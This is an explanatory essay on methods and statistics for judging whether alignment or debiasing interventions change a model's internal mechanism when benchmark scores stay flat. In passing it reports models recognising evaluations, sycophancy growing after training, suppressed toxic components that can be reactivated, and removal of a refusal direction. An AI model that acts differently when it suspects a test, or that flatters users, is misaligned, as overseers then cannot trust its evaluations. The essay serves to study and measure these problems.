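# Showing that an alignment intervention changed a model's mechanism when benchmark scores stay flat

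## What does it mean to change a model's mechanism?

A language model is a program that writes text one word-piece at a time, using a very large set of numbers learned in training. Developers often change a finished model to make it safer or fairer by training it further, adding instructions to its prompt, or editing its internals. Any such change is an alignment intervention. To check the result, they usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, before and after the change. They learn much more from the score about the model's answers than about its mechanism, the internal variables and steps through which it turns an input into an output. If the score stays flat, the intervention may have done nothing, or it may have done something the benchmark cannot detect.

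Even an improved score can leave open whether the model's mechanism changed. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining somebody who defies the stereotype, into three-step procedures for a language model. The researchers delivered the procedures as worked examples in the prompt, as extra training, or as a second pass in which the model revises its first answer. On all three models they tested, the versions with a second pass took the top two average ranks across five bias benchmarks. Mean bias went as low as 2%, with reasoning accuracy at 90%. But the researchers write in their limitations section that they cannot directly verify whether the model now processes social cues differently or has only become better at "benchmark-shaped output".

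They have some indirect evidence. Reasoning accuracy held up, which counts against the idea that the model had just started giving vague answers. Training on gender examples also reduced bias on other dimensions, by up to 14.8%. But a model that generally prefers the neutral answer could show both results. The second pass also works without any training. In that version the weights are unchanged, so whatever stereotype shaped the first answer can still shape it, and the revision corrects the answer afterwards. Extra training alone, the only one of the three methods that alters the model, gave smaller and less consistent reductions in bias.

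### Weights, activations and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on lists of numbers. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a running list of activations and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes this list as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Some concepts, such as gender and harmfulness, correspond at least roughly to a direction, a line in the space of activations along which the concept varies.

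Models first learn by predicting a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on selected examples. Preference training, a common form of fine-tuning, raises the probability of the better of two answers and lowers that of the worse. Prompting adds an instruction, for instance that race must not influence a hiring decision, without changing the weights. Editing changes weights directly, or alters activations while the model runs.

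Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, distinguish prompting, which instructs the model not to use demographic information, from editing, which is meant to remove its ability to represent that information. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares several prompt-based debiasing strategies and finds that none consistently stops a model's existing bias from carrying over.

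Researchers also use internal manipulations, altering activations or weights purely to see what the output depends on, whether or not the model improves.

Bias benchmarks score a model's outputs. CrowS-Pairs, one of the five that Raj and colleagues used, presents pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype, and reports the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotyped sentence. An unbiased model would score 50, but so would a model that chose at random or one with strong stereotypes that happened to cancel out.

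### Three meanings of "the mechanism changed"

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a small experiment in which the researchers knew which cue they wanted the model to use. They trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender alone was enough to get every answer right, and the classifier mostly relied on it. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. The researchers then inspected 67 internal features behind the classifier's decisions, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched those off. Agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, where chance is 50%, and agreement with profession rose to 88.5%.

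In the weakest sense, a mechanism has changed if some weights or activations differ. Almost any training causes such a change, including training the same classifier again on the same biographies in another order. Training on material unrelated to safety can even shift safety-relevant behaviour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge model then rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned.

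The size of the difference in weights doesn't show whether the mechanism changed either. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied preference training to GPT-2 medium to make its text less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Reporting that the weights changed therefore doesn't help a researcher tell whether the mechanism did, because training almost always changes the weights.

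A more useful meaning is that the model's decision now depends on different variables. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) formalize this idea for image classifiers. A model is invariant to a change in one attribute of the input, such as an object's shape or background, if the change does not increase the model's error. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. By this standard, the biography classifier's mechanism changed, because it went from highly sensitive to gender to nearly invariant to it. Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model's invariances unchanged, so a model that learned to rely on a misleading cue may still rely on it after training on clean data.

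Dependence matters in this definition because a model may represent a person's gender without using it in a given decision. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B and reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions, but the model still recognised demographic groups from names. Finding gender in the activations would therefore not show that the debiasing had failed.

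In the most demanding sense, changing a model's mechanism means making its decision depend on the variables the designers intended. The biography classifier could have stopped using gender and started using the length of the text or the hobbies it mentions. A test of gender dependence alone could not distinguish this from the intended change. The classifier's 88.5% agreement with profession on balanced data supports the stronger claim that it uses the intended variables, since a classifier that the researchers trained on balanced data from the start reached 93.0%.

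Only changed dependence and intended dependence are worth proving, because they help us predict what the model will do elsewhere. If we know that a classifier has stopped using gender, we can predict how it will treat a male nurse, which we couldn't do if we knew only that its weights had changed.

### Six explanations of a flat score

If a benchmark score is the same before and after an alignment intervention, at least six things could have happened inside the model. The examples below show that each can occur, though in some of the studies another score changed.

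- No effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines training that pushes a model to answer alike across variations of a prompt, and reliance on spurious correlations fell in 86 of 173 comparisons, about what a coin would give.
- The old mechanism made stronger. In the same experiments sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell in only 43 of 174 comparisons and mostly grew, which a benchmark on some other subject would miss.
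- A local fix for test-like inputs. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias prompts worked in simple hiring tests, but that interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups once the prompts contained realistic details about the company.
- Suppression, where the original computation persists and only its effect on the output is blocked. GPT-2 kept the components that promote toxic words after the training by Lee and colleagues.
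- Test recognition, where the model behaves well because it takes the situation for a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it.
- Replacement of the old mechanism. On male professors and female nurses, gender and profession give identical answers, so the biography classifier could switch from one to the other without moving its score on them.

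Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The consistency-training counts measure behaviour, so "the old mechanism made stronger" is inferred from sycophancy becoming more common. An even split over 173 comparisons shows only that there was no systematic effect, and individual runs may have moved in both directions. A model can mention a test without behaving differently because of it. The explanations can also overlap, since a local fix may well work by suppression. A benchmark can hide any of them if scores can't go any higher or if it has too few questions.

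Suppression is easy to mistake for no change or for a complete repair. Part of each layer in GPT-2 produces its output as a weighted sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, in which each v is a fixed list of weights that makes certain words more likely. The coefficient m depends on how well the current activations match a corresponding "key", another fixed list of weights. Lee and colleagues identified v's that promote toxic words. After preference training, these v's and their keys were practically the same as before, but their coefficients had dropped because small shifts spread over many layers had moved the activations away from the regions that match the toxic keys. The researchers could bring back the toxic text by reactivating the same components.

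This is a real change of mechanism by the standard of dependence, because the output now depends on an offset that did not exist before. But it is seldom what designers wanted if they hoped to remove the capability, and it may not survive further training. *TuCo* (2025) summarises earlier work on synthetic tasks in which fine-tuning formed a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, usually in a small part of the network, and a little more fine-tuning removed it.

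Something similar may happen in debiasing. *I CAN Debias* (2026) locates neurons, many of them in deeper layers, that appear to help models correct their own bias. The paper hypothesizes that one part of the attention system, which moves information between words, still activates biased associations, and that these neurons counteract them before they reach later layers. If this is right, such a model has implicit bias, which *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) defines as bias that a model encodes internally but does not directly express in its answers to realistic tasks.

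The evidence does not show that all safety training is a wrapper. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence from selected models is compatible with the idea that training after the initial phase changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. It warns against extending findings about particular components beyond the models in which researchers observed them. Lee and colleagues' result in GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, shows that suppression is possible but gives little idea of how common it is.

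### Changes that no input reveals

Replacing the variable in the biography classifier has no visible effect on how it classifies male professors and female nurses, but the effect is obvious for male nurses. With many hidden changes, the old and new variables similarly disagree on some input, and a behavioural test that includes that input will expose the difference.

Finding that input can be hard. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the worry that, if a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being evaluated and testers have only finitely many interactions with it, the same results can fit several hypotheses about what the model is really disposed to do. More tests rule out some of these hypotheses but may still leave more than one.

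In a harder case, two networks give the same output on every possible input but work very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, built an example small enough to check. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything a network does. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained another by the usual method to draw the same skull. The evolved network builds the picture from parts that resemble the picture's natural components, while the trained one splits the same information into redundant and tangled pieces.

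These two networks would be mechanistically similar under Lubana and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how models respond to changed inputs. A claim that their mechanisms differ requires a definition that refers to internal variables, along with internal evidence.

According to Kumar and colleagues, a difference in mechanism that no input reveals matters once somebody alters the network. When they varied individual weights, networks with the cleaner organisation were far better at varying the concepts underlying the picture. Developers keep fine-tuning language models, so a model with suppressed toxicity and a model without the toxic components could behave alike today and differ after the next update. The analogy is limited because each image network draws only one picture, whereas a language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to confirm that two different models agree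 on all of them. When tests find no difference between two language models, an input that reveals one may therefore still exist.

### How much a result allows a researcher to claim

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of claim for research that describes models in human terms, such as deception and self-preservation. The levels fit debiasing just as well.

A behavioural claim describes how often a model shows a behaviour in a given setting, under a given scoring method. The 2% mean bias in *Debias It Yourself* supports a claim of this kind. A functional claim describes consequences, for example that recruiters who use the debiased model draw up fairer shortlists across reasonable variations in prompts and users. Where the effect is on people, Gupta and colleagues usually want evidence from people and not only from a judge model. A causal-mechanistic claim explains why the behaviour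 happens. Correlations between activations and behaviour are not enough to support it, so researchers must change the supposed cause, observe the predicted result and test rival explanations.

The cause in a causal-mechanistic claim can be an internal variable, but Gupta and colleagues also allow a training signal or a condition in the prompt. A researcher could therefore show that the debiasing examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, lowered a bias score, and still not know which internal variables the model now uses. Showing that the mechanism changed also requires evidence about those variables. Gupta and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal as a good precedent. Arditi's group found a single direction that governs refusal in several open models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and left their general abilities near the original level.

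A study need not work through every level of evidence in order. A researcher can establish a narrow causal claim without first showing any effect on users. The level needed also depends on the decision. Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or a follow-up study, functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment, and causal-mechanistic evidence suits safety arguments that must hold in unfamiliar conditions.

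Critics may object that precaution cannot wait for this much rigour. If missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, it is sensible to act on preliminary evidence, and demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this, but they distinguish acting on uncertain evidence, which is sometimes right, from describing it as settled. Behavioural evidence can already justify documentation, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but overclaiming diverts limited safety resources and damages the field's credibility.

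The reply seems even stronger for alignment interventions than for the warnings that Gupta and colleagues had in mind. A premature warning usually leads to unnecessary precautions, but a premature claim that training has repaired a model's mechanism may lead a developer to release the model with fewer safeguards. Someone who cares about precaution should therefore want the stricter standard of evidence for such claims.

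## What can a flat score and a small sample establish?

A flat score is informative only if the benchmark could have detected a change. Otherwise, all six explanations of the score remain possible. So before looking inside the model, a researcher should work out how large a change the benchmark would have missed.

### Saturated benchmarks and hidden margins

On a saturated benchmark, models score so close to the limit, or to one another, that noise obscures the remaining differences. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among sixty text benchmarks. For each benchmark, the paper divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary with a fresh set of questions. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. The index equals 1 when the top five models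 tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Of the sixty benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation, and 14 had an index of at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on the noise estimate. The standard error of a score s on n questions is normally √(s(1 − s)/n), but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 2,500 questions. Their method treats the 2,500 questions as 50 and gives a high index of 0.84. With all 2,500, the index is about 0.0001, and the benchmark separates the models easily. In their own check, using the full n left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same category, although the ranking hardly changed. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore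 more sensitive to this choice than the finding that benchmarks with fewer questions tend to be more saturated.

The index measures how crowded the scores are at any level, so five models stuck at 40% would also get a high value. More questions would help separate those models. Near 100%, each added question helps little because the two models being compared get the same result on almost all of them, and a finer measure than pass or fail is often a better choice.

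One such measure is the margin, the log-odds of the desired response against the undesired one. The margin is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and a model with a margin of m nats gives the desired response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If an alignment intervention raises a model's margin for refusing harmful requests from 5 nats to 8, its refusal rate rises from about 99.3% to 99.97%, so it fails one-twentieth as often. But on a test of 100 prompts, the original model has a 51% chance of refusing every time, and the improved model has a 97% chance. Both models therefore get a perfect score in about half of such tests, and the benchmark shows no change.

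A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can measure the margin directly. Each prompt then gives two numbers, such as 5.2 nats before the intervention and 7.9 after, instead of two identical passes. If the margin improves by 3 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, 20 prompts are enough to estimate the average improvement to within about 0.9 nats.

Margins also help predict which answers are unstable. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with versions altered to run more efficiently. They used how far the most probable token led the next one to identify questions whose answers were likely to switch between right and wrong. They could then drop almost half of MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark, while keeping most of the questions that changed.

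The average margin can mislead, since a model with a high average may have a few prompts where the margin is near zero, and most of its failures will come from those. A margin measured on the first word of a refusal also misses a model that starts to refuse and then complies. And a margin is still evidence about outputs, because it is calculated from the same probabilities that produce the answer, so anything that pushes those probabilities the right way will raise it. The toxicity training that left GPT-2's toxic components in place could have raised the margin as much as removing them would have.

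### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Researchers often have only the scores. Suppose a model scores 96% before the intervention and 97% after it, with a p-value of 0.4. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with an effect that matters. If the test is small enough, almost any effect will give a high p-value. Many benchmark comparisons include no statistical test at all. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

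An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. Before the experiment, the researcher fixes a tolerance δ, below which a difference is too small to matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both. The researcher computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 90% of repeated studies, and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. (The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate.) In the example, the interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, so with a tolerance of 2 points, the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

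A near-tie can be inconclusive in the same way. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) revisits a comparison of two ways to train an image model. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a 0-to-1 quality scale. But with only two training runs per method, the equivalence test could not establish that the true difference was within the tolerance of 0.01 (p = 0.33).

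The tolerance must be based on the decision at stake. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set it at 10 percentage points and found twelve models equivalent across the two languages. Four of the twelve showed statistically significant differences of at most 4.8 points. Both results are correct, since a difference can be real and still fall within the tolerance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a tolerance of 5 points for eight models whose scores were at a ceiling, and repeated the test with 3 and 7 to see how much the choice mattered. For refusals of dangerous requests, even 5 points would be far too loose, because a model that fails 1% of the time would count as equivalent to one that fails 5% of the time.

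Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for equivalence tests behind published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a numerical tolerance in advance. Singh also compared answers question by question in 1,707 pairings of a model and a task. In 145 pairings the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right.

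Because of this cancellation, proving equivalence takes many questions. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 maths questions, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calculates that a test with a tolerance of 2 points would need 2,730 questions to have an 80% chance of declaring equivalence if the two versions were truly equal. That figure is too low because the estimate can fall outside the tolerance on either side, and Singh's formula accounts for only one. By the formula in Knopov and Shvai, 2,730 questions give a chance of about 60%, and an 80% chance requires about 3,780.

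When a benchmark score stays flat, changed answers are a useful lead for a researcher interested in mechanisms, because few answers should change if the intervention did nothing. But Kübler and colleagues found that answers also change when nobody has altered the model, through rounding errors that depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together. A fair test compares how many answers changed after the intervention with how many change when the original model is run a second time.

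### What zero failures show

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the n prompts are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. No failures on 100 prompts puts the failure rate below about 3%, whether the model has a margin of 5 nats or 8. No failures on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, puts it below 0.57%, or one in 174.

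The bound is useful, but working out how far a clean result should shift opinion between two particular hypotheses requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a developer who claims that a failure rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%. On 520 prompts, a model with the old rate has a 59% chance of a clean result (0.999⁵²⁰) and a model with the new rate has a 77% chance (0.9995⁵²⁰). The ratio is 0.59/0.77, which is also about 0.77. Somebody who began undecided between the two rates should now give the old one a probability of 44%, so the clean result is very weak evidence of an improvement. Kaur works at the research lab of a security firm, which may have an interest in the shortcomings of benchmarks, but the figures are easy to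 check by hand from the formula.

The same test is more informative about common failures. If the two rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.07, which would take someone who thought both rates equally likely to about 93% confidence in the lower one. One failure would still favour the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of 1.5.

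Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention has halved a 1% failure rate, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of prompts for each model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679.

The first bracket comes from the 5% error rate and the 80% chance of detection, the second is the combined variance of the two models' results, and the divisor is the square of the difference to detect. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model. With 3,679 per model, the researcher should expect about 37 failures before the intervention and 18 after it. With 520 per model, the chance of detecting the improvement is 23% in Kaur's simulations, so a successful intervention would usually seem to have made no difference.

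All of this assumes independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variants of a few templates. A common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results on the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Sampling several answers to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur points to a model card in which Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. From this, a reader can estimate the share of prompts with a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad.

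### Choosing a test that separates the hypotheses

Researchers can also use the likelihood ratio to choose tests. A result is stronger evidence when the rival hypotheses give it more different probabilities, and if they predict the same results, adding prompts doesn't help. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates for red-teaming campaigns, in which experts try repeatedly to make a model misbehave. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one to nine in favour of safety. A fixed benchmark would need around 4,400 prompts with no misbehaviour to give equally strong evidence that a model misbehaves on 0.05% of prompts rather than 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure isn't evidence either way. In practice, measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires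 running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. The rate against safe models is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be safe.

The same reasoning applies to mechanisms. If the biography classifier is tested only on male professors and female nurses, the likelihood ratio between using gender and using profession stays at 1 even after ten thousand examples, because both hypotheses predict the same answers. A handful of male nurses would settle which one it uses. When a researcher suspects that an intervention only suppressed a behaviour, an experiment where suppression and real replacement predict different results is more useful than extra benchmark questions where they predict the same ones.

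### Intervals and paired tests for small samples

Most published error bars on benchmark scores use the normal approximation, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. When a model scores perfectly, s(1 − s) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so 100 refusals out of 100 would seem to prove that the model always refuses. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this method on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

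There are several good replacements, and the choice between them matters much less than dropping the normal approximation. For zero failures in 100 prompts:

- The Wilson interval, an improved approximation, gives a failure rate between 0 and 3.7%.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 0 to 3.6%. It is usually wider than necessary.
- A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gives 0.03% to 3.6%.

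(The upper ends are above 3% because these are two-sided intervals.)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model, and Bayesian methods for more complicated designs. When questions came in groups, such as several about one passage, only a Bayesian model of the grouping achieved the right coverage in their simulations. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but it is unreliable for rare failures, since zero failures in 5,000 prompts still gives an interval of zero width. The Bayesian interval can also mislead when failures are rare. Treating every failure rate as equally likely before the test implies an expected rate of 50%, which is implausible for a model with safety training, and with few failures this assumption can noticeably affect the interval.

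When both models answer the same prompts, a paired test uses the data much better. McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts on which the two models had different results, and counts how many favour each model. If the intervention made no difference to the failure rate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model. When eight disagreements all favour the new model, the two-sided p-value is the chance that all eight would go the same way, in either direction, which is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008. Five out of five gives only p = 0.06, so a study needs at least six disagreements to reach 0.05. The result can still be significant if a few disagreements go the other way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with 20 test cases in which one method fixes eight errors and introduces one, which gives p = 0.04.

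Suppose the original model fails on 38 of 100 prompts and the new one fails on 30 of those 38. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.23. A paired test, which looks only at the eight prompts whose results changed, gives 0.008. Prompts that are hard for both models add noise to each model's score but not to the paired comparison. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for two models with accuracy near 50% that disagree on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the variance of the difference fivefold. With paired tests, they could detect real losses of accuracy as small as 0.3%.

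McNemar's test detects only a net change. In Singh's maths example, 9.1% of answers changed one way and 8.5% the other, so the test would find almost no difference even though 17.6% of the answers had changed. It tests whether one model is better than another, and a non-significant result doesn't show that they behave alike.

### Why a training method needs repeated runs

The tests so far compare two particular models, which is enough to support a claim that one released model refuses more often than its predecessor. But a claim that a training method makes models refuse more often covers every model the method could have produced. Those models can differ because the order of the training examples, and sometimes the starting values of new weights, depend on a random seed, a number that sets the computer's random choices.

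The seed can have a large effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek, then repeated one training run with new seeds, for three runs in total. Accuracy varied more between seeds than it did with any change to data or method that the researchers had tested, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. They estimate that establishing their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs for each version of the training.

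Adding test questions cannot solve this problem. Knopov and Shvai divide the variance of a result into σ², which comes from differences between training runs, and v, which comes from the limited set of questions. With r runs per method, the variance of the difference between two methods is 2(σ² + v)/r. A larger test shrinks only v. In their simulations, 95% intervals that accounted for variance from the questions but not from the runs contained the true value only 53% of the time when runs differed greatly. For the image-model comparison that ended with p = 0.33, they find that two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence, even if the methods were truly equal. An 80% chance would need 12 runs per method, but that estimate rests on a variance estimated from four runs and is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 3,542.

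Counting questions as if they were training runs is pseudoreplication, the error of treating related observations as independent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) warns that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 training seeds. This mistake can make differences appear significant. In *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), the differences are significant if one counts all 90 pairs of results as independent, but not if one counts properly. A safe remedy is to reduce each run to a single number, such as its refusal rate, and compare those numbers.

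An alignment intervention is best compared with control training runs that use the same amount and format of data but leave out the content that is supposed to matter. A permutation test can then compare the two groups. With three runs in each group, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results to label "treated", all equally likely if the intervention did nothing. Even if every treated run beats every control run, the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.10, because the reverse labelling is equally extreme. With four runs per group, there are 70 labellings and the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029.

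| Runs per arm | Smallest p-value, separate arms | Smallest p-value, runs paired by seed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

Pairing runs that share a seed can remove some noise, but the test then swaps labels only within pairs. This allows fewer relabelings, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

How to interpret a negative result depends on the smallest p-value the test could have produced. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports a permutation test with p = 0.17 where the smallest possible value was 0.017, so the test could have found an effect but did not. With three runs per arm, 0.10 is the smallest possible p-value, so a result of 0.10 means the data favoured the intervention as strongly as they could.

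Three runs can still be convincing when the effect is large. *DACE* (2026) compares two methods of safety training with three seeds each. On one set of attacks, the average success rates differ by 12.8 points, with standard deviations between seeds of 1.6 and 0.7. A two-sided permutation test with so few seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.10, but a t-test gives one well below 0.01. The t-test assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, which three runs cannot confirm, but with a gap this wide the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The same seeds show no reliable difference between the methods in following harmless instructions.

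The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends at least ten seeds, but alignment studies often use only one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports rates from a single fine-tuned model per setting, with a check of five runs in one setting. *SHARD* (2026) drew five sets of responses from one trained model because there was too little computing power to retrain with several seeds. The paper acknowledges that this measures randomness in the model's answers, not in training. Ten training runs are not feasible for the largest models. Researchers can then restrict the claim to the one model they trained, or establish the method's effect on smaller models and argue separately that it carries over.

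### Testing many layers, probes or prompts

Looking inside a model multiplies the number of tests. A researcher who trains ten probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from activations) on each of 32 layers and compares each probe's results before and after the intervention runs 320 tests. At the 5% level, about 16 of those tests will be significant even if the intervention changed nothing.

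*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper gets the same kind of result from a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many activation patterns across the model's layers correlate with whether a film review is positive (p < 0.05).

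The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 320 tests at the 0.05 level, each p-value has to be below 0.00016. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. Suppose five layers give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three layers count as discoveries, while Bonferroni's correction would accept only the first.

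Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies another method that limits this expected share to features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of candidate concepts. It suggests researchers could report that "at most 10%" of its 129 discoveries are false. That is slightly too strong, because the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated studies, and the share in any one study may be higher. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that Benjamini–Hochberg relies on independent tests. Neighbouring layers of a transformer are far from independent, because each one adds to the same running list of activations.

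Correcting for multiple tests is hard with few training runs. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.025 for two tests, so no result could remain significant after correcting for looking at two layers. It is therefore better to name one layer and one measure in advance, or to choose them using some of the runs and test them on the rest.

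Researchers should also count their scoring choices. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting a model's final answer raised its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 23% to 57%, with no change in what the model wrote. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety could depend on the benchmark and on the automated judge. Some of their models had learned to answer exam questions with a single letter and answered harmful requests the same way, and the judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A researcher who scores an intervention on four benchmarks, using two judges for each, and reports only the best result has run eight tests.

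Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix a comparison with the wrong baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe trained on a random network predicts the sentiment of reviews better than chance, because even random weights preserve some information about the input words. To find out what training contributed, a researcher has to compare the trained network with a randomised one. For an alignment intervention, the comparison has to be with a model from a control training run.

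## What do tests unlike the training data show?

A control training run can show that the content of an intervention, rather than fine-tuning in general, changed a model's answers. Researchers can then use a stress test to learn which features of the input those answers depend on. A stress test uses inputs deliberately unlike those in the training data or the benchmark. As with the male nurses in the biography experiment, models that rely on different features should give different answers where those features conflict. A stress test therefore works best when it starts from a specific guess about which features the model relies on.

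### Models that match on one test and differ on another

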